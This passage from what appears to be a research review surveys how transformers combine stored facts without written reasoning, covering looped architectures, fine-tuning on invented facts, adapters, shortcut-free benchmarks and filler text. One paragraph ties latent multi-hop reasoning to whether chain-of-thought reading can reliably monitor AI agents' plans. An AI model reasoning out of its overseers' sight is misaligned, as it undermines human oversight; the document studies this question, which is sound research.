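Zhang and Chen could not reproduce this success. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* they use the same two graphs, but write the facts as short sentences, such as "Imagine 's performer is John Lennon" and "Imagine 's performer 's spouse is Yoko Ono". They compare answer-only training, where the model learns to predict just the final entity, as in most controlled studies, with next-token training, where it learns to predict every token, as language models do.

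An eight-layer transformer, a plain loop and DiscoLoop all stayed at or below 1.2% on the second graph under both kinds of training. Zhang and Chen therefore designed Baton, a family of looped models. Each position has an extra slot that holds the input token's embedding during the first loop. Between the loops, the model replaces this embedding with a weighted average of embeddings, calculated as in DiscoLoop. In the second loop, later positions can read the slot through attention, almost as if the bridge entity's name were in the text.

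The three variants differ in how they find the bridge entity:

- **Baton-H** uses the prediction of the ordinary hidden state at each position.
- **Baton-Q₀** adds a separate stream of states that has no training target of its own. At every position, this stream receives roughly the embedding of "is", so after "Imagine 's performer" it tends to predict the performer, as in a single-triple sentence.
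- **Baton-Q** uses the same kind of stream but writes the bridge one position earlier.

The table gives accuracy on the second graph, averaged over four to six runs. The final figure is the average over the last 500 of 3,000 epochs.

| Model | Answer-only, peak → final | Next-token, peak → final |
|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% → 99% | 0% → 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% → 29% | 69% → 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% → 99% | 78% → 49% |

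With answer-only training, Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ peaked at 98–100% in every run, although no entity in the second graph had ever served as a bridge in a two-hop example. Zhang and Chen propose that a model needs to meet three conditions to do this:

1. Both hops run the computation that answers single triples.
2. The bridge entity enters the second hop as its token embedding.
3. The position that gives the answer can't read a decoded copy of the answer from the first loop.

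The eight-layer transformer does not meet the first condition because its layers have separate weights. Baton-H does not meet it either under next-token training. After "Imagine 's performer 's", the correct next token is "spouse", so training makes the hidden state encode a prediction of the relation, and that goes into the slot instead of John Lennon. When Zhang and Chen removed this one target, Baton-H's peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, though its accuracy later fell to 6%.

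The plain loop doesn't meet the second condition because it passes on only a hidden state. To test this condition, Zhang and Chen put an undecoded hidden state into Baton-Q₀'s slot and predicted that the model would fail. With answer-only training, accuracy on the second graph never settled above 3%, although the state predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. Accuracy on the first graph was still 92–94%, so the model could learn to read undecoded states for entities it had practiced using as bridges.

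The third condition prevents copying. Baton-Q breaks it in single-triple sentences, because its earlier slot already holds the answer when the answer position reads that slot in the second loop. By the end of answer-only training, the model copied 98–100% of its single-triple answers for the second graph from this slot, so those sentences no longer trained the lookup that the second hop needs. Hiding the slot raised Baton-Q's final accuracy from 29% to 80%.

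These tests support the account, but Zhang and Chen derived the conditions partly from the failures that the conditions explain. They predicted only the outcome of the undecoded-slot test in advance. The conditions also don't explain why Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ lost some accuracy late in answer-only training when they used rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order.

### Why DiscoLoop works in one study and fails in the other

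Differences in the ratio of two-hop examples, the sentence format and the loss can't explain the conflicting results for DiscoLoop. Zhang and Chen also trained it on the symbols that Fu and colleagues used, with the same number of examples and a target only on the last token. It scored 11% on the first graph and zero on the second. It never generalized to the second graph in 32 runs that varied the learning rate, weight decay and other settings.

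In all 32 runs, the first loop kept answering the two-hop training questions, and in the runs Zhang and Chen examined, the second loop copied that answer. DiscoLoop makes this easy because it feeds back the decoded prediction at every position, including the answer position. When they swapped the fed-back answer for a wrong entity, the model output that entity for 99% of training questions and every test question. Swapping the fed-back bridge changed the answer to match the new bridge for at most 1% of questions.

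Without the feedback at the answer position, two runs on the symbols reached 97% and 100% on the second graph. Swapping the bridge in these runs changed the answer as it should in 94% and 99% of cases. Feeding back the bridge therefore worked in both studies, but their results differ on whether the full DiscoLoop escapes the copying solution by itself. Fu and colleagues don't give the model size or the full training settings for this task, and Zhang and Chen don't know which setting makes the difference.

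### When a plain loop is enough

The conflicting results for plain loops are easier to reconcile. This table compares their accuracy on questions that combine two OOD facts.

| Study | What has no two-hop practice | φ | Format | Plain loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yue and colleagues | 5% of facts | 12.6 | symbols | improves slowly |
| Kohli and colleagues | 5% of facts | 7.2 | symbols | succeeds after long training |
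| Zhang and colleagues | 5% of facts | 7.2 | symbols | 84% |
| Fu and colleagues | a whole graph | 2 | symbols | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | a whole graph | 2 | symbols | at most 1% |
| Zhang and Chen | a whole graph | 2 or 4 | sentences | at most 7.2% |

The format matters for ID questions, where Zhang and Chen's plain loop scored 78% with symbols and about 15% with sentences. But the loop failed on the second graph in both formats, so the format can't be the main cause of that failure. Next-token training can't be the main cause either, because the loop also failed with answer-only training.

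The ratio φ is a more likely cause. When Zhang and Chen doubled it from 2 to 4, the plain loop with answer-only training answered every ID question but still almost no OOD ones. It might still succeed at a higher φ. Each triple in these graphs has ten continuations, so φ could go up to 10, and a run at 7.2 would be a fair comparison with the studies that succeeded.

The kind of split probably matters too. With the 5% split, the second loop is trained to use almost every entity's hidden state, but in the two-graph task it isn't trained to use any from the second graph. The similarity measurements fit this explanation. The bridge state's similarity to the embedding was 0.68 in Zhang and colleagues' successful model and 0.27 on Fu and colleagues' second graph, although the models differ in other ways.

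Training length also differs. Zhang and colleagues trained their looped model for 1.2 million steps, or roughly 16,000 epochs, compared with 3,000 epochs in both two-graph studies. Since out-of-distribution accuracy tends to rise last, some runs may have failed because they stopped too soon.

### What changes when the model predicts every token

Baton-Q₀ meets all three conditions under next-token training, but its accuracy on the second graph peaks at 78% on average and then falls to 49%. Zhang and Chen split the training signal into parts to find the cause.

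Suppose that John Lennon has ten relations in the graph, and that only two training sentences begin "Imagine 's performer 's". One continues with "spouse" and the other with "birthplace". Three different targets are possible for the next token:

- A predictor that knows the facts but treats all entities alike would give each of the ten relations 10%. Call this p_ref.
- The frequencies in the training set are 50% for "spouse" and 50% for "birthplace". Call this p_train.
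- The sentence at hand has one actual next token, say "spouse", with 100%. Call this y.

The gradient with respect to the model's output scores is its predicted distribution q minus y, which splits exactly into three terms:

q − y = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − y)

The first term moves the model towards the general pattern. The second moves it towards memorising which relations happened to follow these words in training. The third depends on the input sentence and averages to zero over the training set.

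Zhang and Chen removed the terms by changing the targets wherever the context leaves the next token open. Because they had generated the data themselves, they could do this exactly.

| Target at the open positions | Terms left | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| actual next token (y) | all three | 78% | 49% |
| training frequencies (p_train) | general pattern and memorising | 93% | 73% |
| equal treatment (p_ref) | general pattern | 93% | 58% |
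| none (answer-only training) | none | 99% | 99% |

Removing the sentence-by-sentence noise raised peak accuracy and delayed the decline. Also removing the reward for memorising gave no further gain. Accuracy still fell when only the general pattern was left, so neither noise nor memorised frequencies can be the whole cause.

Most of the accuracy loss in that last case came from predicting the second relation. When Zhang and Chen dropped this target and kept the other equal-treatment targets, final accuracy was 99%. When they added only this target to answer-only training, final accuracy fell to 37%. With ordinary targets, dropping it raised final accuracy only to 61%, so other predictions also reduce accuracy.

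The decline happens in the second hop. At the end of training, the model still answered every triple from the second graph correctly, and in nearly all runs it wrote the right bridge for at least 86% of the questions. Putting the true bridge into the slot raised accuracy by at most 18 points. It is still unknown why predicting a relation should damage the second hop, and no single change to weight decay, the learning rate or another optimizer setting prevented the damage.

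This matters for ordinary language models because they train on every token, and in text a description of an entity is often followed by more information about it. Success under answer-only training may therefore overstate what the same architecture would learn from text. The decline would also be easy to miss, because accuracy on single triples and on ID two-hop questions stayed at 100%. But the experiments used models with about 3.4 million parameters, one sentence template and a low φ, so it's too early to say that large models lose the ability in the same way.

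### Looped language models trained on text

Looping works in ordinary pretraining, but the tests so far provide little evidence about combining stored facts. Fu and colleagues trained three models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, a small gain over the plain loop's 49.3. None of the benchmarks isolates two-hop recall.

Ouro is a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that these models match others of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks, and attributes this to using knowledge better rather than to storing more of it. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, found that Ouro's accuracy on simple two-hop questions rose from 58–65% after one loop to 94–99.5% after three, while its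 one-hop accuracy was high from the start. However, their prompts contained both facts, so the model had to combine them but didn't have to recall them from its weights.

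## New facts added to a large language model by fine-tuning

Anyone training a language model on a private knowledge graph will probably fine-tune a pretrained model rather than start from random weights. Ordinary text is full of two-step descriptions, so a pretrained model might already be able to combine facts and need only the facts themselves. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this with invented facts, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data.

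### Two invented facts

The training data cover 693 invented chains of three entities, such as Russ, his spouse Hay, and Hay's birthplace, a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the data include the two single facts and a two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered once directly and once with the spouse named first. For the other 243 chains, the data include only the two single facts, always in separate documents. Each fact and each answered question appears in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

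All the facts in the 243 held-out chains are therefore OOD, and none of the people in them is a bridge in a two-hop example. This is the strict kind of split, like the one with two separate graphs.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four recalled the single facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without chain of thought, their accuracy on those questions was no better than chance, which would be about 0.4% if the 243 answers were all different cities.

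An accuracy near zero could still hide partial learning, so the loss of the two open models was also measured on both the right answer and an answer taken from another test question. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, meaning the models gave the right city no more probability than any other city in the test.

The ratio φ is only 0.5 here (450 two-hop questions for 900 ID facts), and Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too low. But standard transformers trained from scratch also failed on OOD-OOD questions at much higher ratios, so more examples of the same kind might not have helped.

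They also tried two ways of making the second step easier. In one, they trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12–24, so that the model would reach them in the right order. Loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. In the other, they added a training term that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in layer 10 at the end of the phrase that describes her. The model learned this on the training questions but not on the held-out ones, so this attempt provides little evidence about the second step.

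### One invented fact and one natural fact

The result changed when only the first fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. The model had to recall the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from pretraining. They used 17 datasets, each with about 20 invented facts, and 63 types of two-hop question.

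The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. Without chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew both facts for at most about 65% of the questions, so the compositionality gap was still roughly 70% or more.

Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses of a common answer. The loss is better evidence. It was much lower on the right answers than on shuffled answers from the same test set, which were just as common overall, so the model was using information about the particular person.

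The table compares all the conditions for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| The two facts | Accuracy without chain of thought | Loss on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | chance | same as for a random answer |
| Both invented, in the same document | above chance | better than for a random answer |
| The same, with facts from 10 other chains mixed in | chance | better than for a random answer |
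| Both invented, in the prompt | above chance | not reported |
| First invented, second natural | about 20% | much better than for a random answer |

Balesni and colleagues count the same-document result as successful composition, but their explanation suggests the model may be taking a shortcut. If "Russ" and "Showing" always occur in the same document, the model can learn to predict one from the other without using Hay. When both facts are in the prompt, the model has to join them but doesn't have to recall them.

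### From a "curse" to a narrower claim

The paper first appeared in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. That version concluded that language models lack a general ability to do latent two-hop reasoning and can combine only facts they have already seen together. It also suggested that this limitation might be fundamental.

The first version of the paper didn't include the results for half-invented facts. Those results contradict that version's conclusion, since no document could have mentioned both Nadia and Odersky. The revised paper says that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning" and warns that failures in artificial experiments can be as misleading as successes that come from shortcuts.

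The difference matters for AI safety, which partly motivated the study. If models had to write down even two-step reasoning, people could monitor an AI agent's plans by reading its chain of thought. The revised paper recommends testing such monitoring directly on agents instead of inferring its reliability from two-hop questions.

### Where a new fact has to be stored

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model combines a new fact with an old one. They put the new fact in either position:

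- **New fact first:** after learning "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model has to say which language people in John Doe's city speak.
- **New fact second:** after learning "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", the model has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

One proposed explanation is that three groups of components, called extractive structures, work together. A component is one MLP or attention head at one layer and token position. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the question and send the informative components the right input, such as a representation of John Doe. Downstream components turn the informative components' output, such as Tokyo, into the answer.

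To find these components, Feng and colleagues measured changes in R, the log-probability of the right answer:

- The informative score is R[W_C ← W′_C] − R. It is the gain from giving component C its fine-tuned weights W′_C while every other component keeps its original ones.
- The downstream score is R[y_C ← f_C(z′_C, W_C)] − R. Here C keeps its original weights W_C, but its output y_C is calculated from z′_C, the input it receives when the earlier layers are fine-tuned.
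- The upstream score measures how much more R depends on C's output once the later layers have their fine-tuned weights.

In OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, the early and middle MLPs at the person's name mattered most for a new first fact, while the late MLPs at the last token mattered most for a new second fact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also finds that models retrieve fine-tuned facts in two places, at the entity's own tokens and at the last token.

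Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing some layers during fine-tuning. The table shows the average rank of the correct two-hop answer among 20 options, where 0 is first place and random ranking would average 9.5.

| Layers frozen | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.5 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled every new fact when asked about it alone. So single-fact recall doesn't show whether a fact is stored where the model needs it to answer a two-hop question. Resetting layers after ordinary fine-tuning showed that the model stores new facts throughout the network, but disproportionately in the early and middle layers.

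In their layer-order experiment, Balesni and colleagues trained the second facts into layers 12–24 of Llama and kept the last eight of its 32 layers frozen. In OLMo, a new second fact needed those last layers. The two models may differ, but the experiment doesn't rule out that Llama failed because the second facts were stored in the wrong layers.

### How a model learns to use new facts

Feng and colleagues suggest that extractive structures form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can then learn to derive the consequence from the stored fact instead of memorising the two separately.

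To test this, they assigned an animal to each of 20 cities and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe has the "dax" relation to Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then he has the "wug" relation to the tiger. They trained models on both facts about each of 80 people, then taught them only the "dax" facts about 20 new people and tested them on the "wug" facts. Models did much better on the new people when they had learned the 80 people's "dax" facts before the "wug" facts, or both together, than when they had learned the "wug" facts first. Models that learned the "wug" facts first still improved a little, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

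They also added the weight change from the "wug" stage to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A weight change from training on "wug" statements alone improved it only to 8.38. So the weight change from the "wug" stage contained a reusable step from city to animal, along with some memorised answers.

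These effects depend on the training settings. At a learning rate of 1e-5, OLMo learned the single facts as well as at 3e-6 but did worse on two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same patterns more weakly and had more trouble when the new fact came second.

### Why two new facts are harder than one

Balesni and colleagues propose that the model represents "Hay" differently as the output of one fact than as the input to the next, the same mismatch that identity examples address. They find it surprising that one natural fact is enough to overcome this mismatch, and they don't explain why it is.

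One possible reason is that the model has already practiced using the natural fact. Pretraining text has probably required it to identify Scala's creator from a description of the language, so the half-invented questions resemble the OOD-ID type, which small transformers eventually learn. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports the related idea that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer without chain of thought. But practice with the particular fact can't be strictly necessary in a pretrained model, because OLMo could use a new fact in the second position.

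The bridge entities in the successful cases, Scala and Tokyo, were also both familiar to the models before fine-tuning, while Hay, as a person, was not. As Lin and colleagues argue, pretraining may already have connected the input and output forms of familiar names. Testing this would require two new facts joined by a real entity, and an experiment with adapters comes close to that design.

### One adapter for each hop

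A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a small set of added weights that stores what a model learns in fine-tuning while the original weights stay fixed. Organisations can train adapters on separate data and combine them later without sharing the data. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of an assistant that works out an employee's tax rate. It needs to know whom the employee is married to and where that spouse lives, and these two facts may be stored in different systems.

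In one study, researchers trained one adapter on facts about 100 marriages and another on where the spouses live. They combined the two either by averaging the adapters' weights or by using Arrow, which weights each adapter by how well it matches the input. The six base models had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Names and places | Two adapters combined | One adapter trained on both hops |
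|---|---|---|
| Both invented | 0–6% | 0–3% |
| Both real, but falsely paired | 1–8.8% | at most 10.9% |

The combined adapters failed even though the prompt asked for chain of thought. Combining adapters can't be the only problem, because a single adapter trained on both hops did no better. The second row also suggests that when both facts are new, a familiar bridge entity isn't enough to connect them. But these facts contradicted what the models already knew (in one example, Barack Obama was married to Madonna), so they may have been unusually hard to use.

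Chen and colleagues also prove that adding two adapters doesn't enable a simplified, single-layer transformer to combine the facts they encode. Each adapter changes the output in proportion to how closely the input resembles the adapter's training question. A two-hop question partly resembles both training questions, so the model outputs a mixture of their two answers, the spouse and the city. A single-layer transformer has nowhere to look up a second fact after finding the first, so the proof provides little evidence about deep models.

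Arrow's accuracy on the real names rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% when both adapters were also trained on single facts and written-out two-hop answers about invented people. With direct answers in place of the written steps, it stayed between 1% and 11.8%. Examples that used partly different relations worked almost as well in most of the models, so training on written steps seems to have mattered more than training on the particular pair of relations.

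### What to expect from a company's or a field's graph

A company might fine-tune a model on triples that record which engineer maintains each machine and which office each engineer works in. The model should learn to answer questions about either fact alone. If it has to answer immediately, it will probably fail when asked which office a machine's engineer works in, because both facts are private.

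The model is more likely to answer correctly when the second fact is public, such as the country in which the engineer's city lies. Even then, accuracy was only 20% in Balesni and colleagues' experiments and roughly 30% in Shi's, which is too low for practical use. A model fine-tuned on a graph of an established scientific field should do better than one fine-tuned on a company's graph, because its pretraining data will already have included many of the field's entities and facts.

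The simplest remedy is to let the model write out the intermediate entity, but the fine-tuning data should include worked examples. Chain-of-thought answers became much worse without these examples in the experiments of Balesni and colleagues. Another option is to retrieve the relevant triples and put them in the prompt. Writing linked facts into the same document may also help, but only for the pairs that someone has written together. If each of a graph's 10,000 triples leads to five others, the graph has 50,000 linked pairs.

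Models are most likely to succeed at latent answering when many entities share a few familiar bridge entities, as the people in the "dax" experiment shared 20 cities. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a way to predict which existing knowledge can support new facts of this kind. They gave each continent an arbitrary animal label, taught models the labels of some places and tested them on others. For example, a model taught that Paris is "crab" should also label Munich "crab", because both cities are in Europe.

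Across 70 relations and eleven models, success correlated with how well a simple linear classifier could predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's hidden state for the place. The correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92, and it remained strong after controlling for how well the model recalled the original fact. A company could run the same check before fine-tuning, although it hasn't been tried on ordinary two-hop questions.

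Newer models may do better than these predictions suggest. On familiar facts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions without chain of thought, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The invented-fact experiments used much older models, so a company should test its own model on pairs of private facts that never appear together in the training data.

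## Facts a large language model already knows: shortcuts and measured success

Large language models combine facts from pretraining far more often than they combine two invented facts, though still not reliably. In the newest systematic test, *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues switched off written reasoning in three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, and asked questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They scored each model only on questions whose single facts it had already answered correctly. Depending on the model, 37% to 64% of the two-hop answers were right, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%.

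No model scored above 12% on questions with four or more hops. The model that scored 64% on two-hop questions would have scored about 26% (0.64³) on four-hop ones if each later hop had succeeded as often as the second. The actual decline is steeper, so later hops seem harder than earlier ones.

These figures count right answers, and a right answer doesn't always mean that the model combined two facts.

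### Right answers without the bridge entity

The starting entity and the answer may appear together in the training text. For example, many articles mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, partly because she has a songwriting credit on the song.

The answer may also be common. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. But the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so it would be the best guess even for someone who didn't know when she was born. She is also American, so her name and the answer often appear together.

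The wording of a two-hop question sometimes reveals the answer. For example, "In which country is the city where Air France has its headquarters?" formally requires two hops, but the airline's name contains the answer.

Shortcuts affect model editing as well as test scores. If a model stores "the spouse of the president" as a separate fact, teaching it who the new president is won't change its answer about the spouse. Yang and colleagues point out that editing single facts can never be enough if a model recalls the consequences of those facts instead of inferring them.

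Detkov and colleagues removed some shortcuts from their questions, which they built from 30 Wikidata relations between popular entities. They dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly links two non-adjacent entities, or in which an entity's name contains the name of a later one. The second rule would exclude the Air France question. The first rule is weaker because two names can appear together in thousands of documents even if no Wikidata triple links them. Some of the 37% to 64% may therefore still come from association.

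### Looking for the bridge inside Llama 2

An early approach was to look for the two steps inside the model, regardless of whether the final answer was right. Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 with 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first hop, they compared this prompt with one that described someone else, such as the singer of "Thriller". They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the hidden state at the end of the description pointed to the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. In the later layers, this score was higher for the "Superstition" prompt about 70% of the time.

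To test the second hop, the researchers altered the hidden state to raise the score for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions should move closer if the model uses the bridge entity, and they did so about 60% of the time.

Each test has two possible outcomes, so chance is 50% for each and 25% for both together. The second-hop result is only ten points above chance, compared with twenty for the first hop. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, close to the 42% expected if they were independent (0.7 × 0.6). The average is therefore little evidence that the model uses the bridge more when it recalls the bridge better.

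Results varied widely between types of question. For up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models recalled the bridge entity, the first hop, more often, but the evidence that they used it stayed about the same.

Yang and colleagues suggest this could reflect a basic limitation of current architectures or pretraining. They also say their figures may be a lower bound, since they looked for the bridge in one place and it may be spread over several layers and tokens. The result may also be weak because the alteration strengthens Stevie Wonder's name as an output, while later work found that a model can represent an entity differently as an output than as an input to the next fact. The alteration might then do little even in a model that does take two steps.

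### SOCRATES: 80% through countries, 5% through years

In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) removed shortcuts before measuring accuracy. They built a dataset called SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". The Olympics question is one of their examples of the shortcut problem.

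They excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. They also chose relations and facts carefully, and removed cases that a model could get right by guessing or by matching part of a name. Because the developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, the first filter makes it unlikely that a training document contained both the starting entity and the answer, but can't rule it out.

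The study reports latent composability, the share of questions a model answers correctly among those whose single facts it knows. This equals one minus the compositionality gap. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. They did much better overall when they could write out the steps.

A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, since the measure leaves out questions whose facts the model doesn't know. The number of possible bridge entities probably can't explain it either, because there are about 200 countries, and most questions about modern people and events involve about that many years or fewer.

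A representation of the bridge entity formed inside the model more often for question types with higher composability, so at least part of the trouble with years seems to come before the second lookup. This does not explain why models form representations of countries so much more readily than representations of years.

A plausible reason is that models get much more practice recalling facts about an unnamed country than about an unnamed year. Ordinary text often mentions a person or company and then facts about their country, such as its language, laws or currency. It rarely mentions a person and then an unrelated event from the year they were born. This explanation would match the experiments on made-up graphs, where success depended on how often a fact had served as the second hop, but the SOCRATES results don't test it directly.

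The filter may also make the questions harder than typical ones. Famous entities share documents with almost everything connected to them, so a strict rule against shared documents will tend to remove them. Results on the remaining questions are better evidence of composition, but they may underestimate how often a model composes facts about very familiar entities.

### Questions that nobody is likely to have written down

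In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt handled shortcuts by joining facts that nobody would have a reason to join, rather than by searching for shared documents. One question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died.

Every chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an atomic number, someone's age at death or the number of seats in a state legislature. The number then leads to one of three things:

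- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that was that number to join the union, and from there perhaps to its motto, its flower or its number of counties
- the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus that number, and from there perhaps to the year or day of the month on which an Oscar or Nobel winner was born

Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers and intermediate values, so that always guessing the most common one of either would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

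The models had to answer immediately. The table shows their accuracy with and without filler text (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question).

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Claude Opus 4. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

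Unlike the figures from Detkov and colleagues, these percentages include questions for which the model may not know both facts. If Gemini 3 Pro knew each fact 90% of the time, it would know both for 81% of the two-hop questions, and a score of 60% overall would mean it answered about 74% of those correctly.

The Gemini figures also have a technical weakness. Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted an answer as wrong if the service returned any reasoning with it. This unusual format may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned but the service didn't return the reasoning, which would have raised them.

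Accuracy depended a good deal on the choice of facts. When two-hop questions were limited to a subset of facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He tentatively attributes the drop to Gemini knowing obscure award winners unusually well. Because the choice of facts can change accuracy this much, small differences between models or benchmarks aren't very informative.

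Most of these questions have a number as the bridge, and some have a year. The best models in the SOCRATES study scored 5% on a similar type of question, so Gemini's 60% suggests that newer models have improved at it, although the two question sets differ.

### Two lookups side by side and two in a row

Greenblatt also tested questions that need several facts but not in sequence. In January 2023, Leo Gao had asked whether by 2026 a model could add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each did this correctly in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never did.

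Larger sets of similar questions gave the same contrast.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| The element whose atomic number is that sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The only extra step in the second row is naming an element from its atomic number. This is easy by itself, but it is probably harder here because it has to come after the addition. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, as the small transformers did when they compared two OOD facts. It can't look up the element until it has the sum, so that lookup has to happen in the remaining layers.

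More recent models can probably take more steps. In informal tests with about two dozen newly written questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered some chains of four or five steps without writing any reasoning, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed only two or three. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which would fit the evidence that reusing the same layers helps with later steps. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that looping is the cause.

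### Why filler text helps

Counting to 300 helps a model find an element, even though the numbers contain no information about the question. The model processes each number through all its layers and can attend to the question again each time. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in open models, whose hidden states they could examine. One of their tasks asks for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, so the bridge entity is a city and the second step is spelling. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2. On their tasks, filler had to come between the question and the answer, and putting it before the question didn't help.

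With filler, the position that gives the answer attends less to the question and more to the filler, which itself attends to the question. The logit lens also shows intermediate results at the filler positions. In a task that adds two recalled numbers, the first number appears early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 gets the sum wrong, usually both numbers are visible but the sum isn't, which means the model has recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

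To check that the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored states at the filler positions from one addition question into another. The answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking and became the output in 13% of cases.

Filler can't replace a written chain of thought, though, because it adds positions but no layers. If a city's name first becomes available in layer 20, the layers below can't use it at any later position. On a task with a chain of equations, Brauer and colleagues found that intermediate results appeared in the same layer order with or without filler, but were spread over more positions with it. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler may therefore give a model more chances to retrieve a fact in time, without removing the limit on the number of successive steps.

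### When both facts are in the prompt

Models with 8 billion parameters gave a quite different result. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares transformers with other architectures using 64 models trained from scratch, most of them on 1 trillion tokens of web text. The results for all 64 were public by December 2025.

The prompt for the two-hop test has seven short sentences. Three give the birth years of three people, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The last is unfinished, such as "Bob was born in the year of", and the model has to continue it. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

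Almost every model stayed within five points of that figure. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. The models could read the prompt, since they answered at least 99.1% of one-hop questions correctly when there was no unrelated text. Other wordings and other attributes, such as cities and colleges, gave similar results.

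This test doesn't require the model to recall facts from its weights, which is the step that has caused the most trouble elsewhere. The model therefore can't fail because the second fact is stored in the wrong layers. It only needs to find "Ann" in the statement about Bob and then find Ann's year. It could do this while reading, by attending back to 1987 when it reaches Ann's name in the statement about Bob and storing the year at that position until the question comes. Because the names are random, the model can't have learned the answer from web text.

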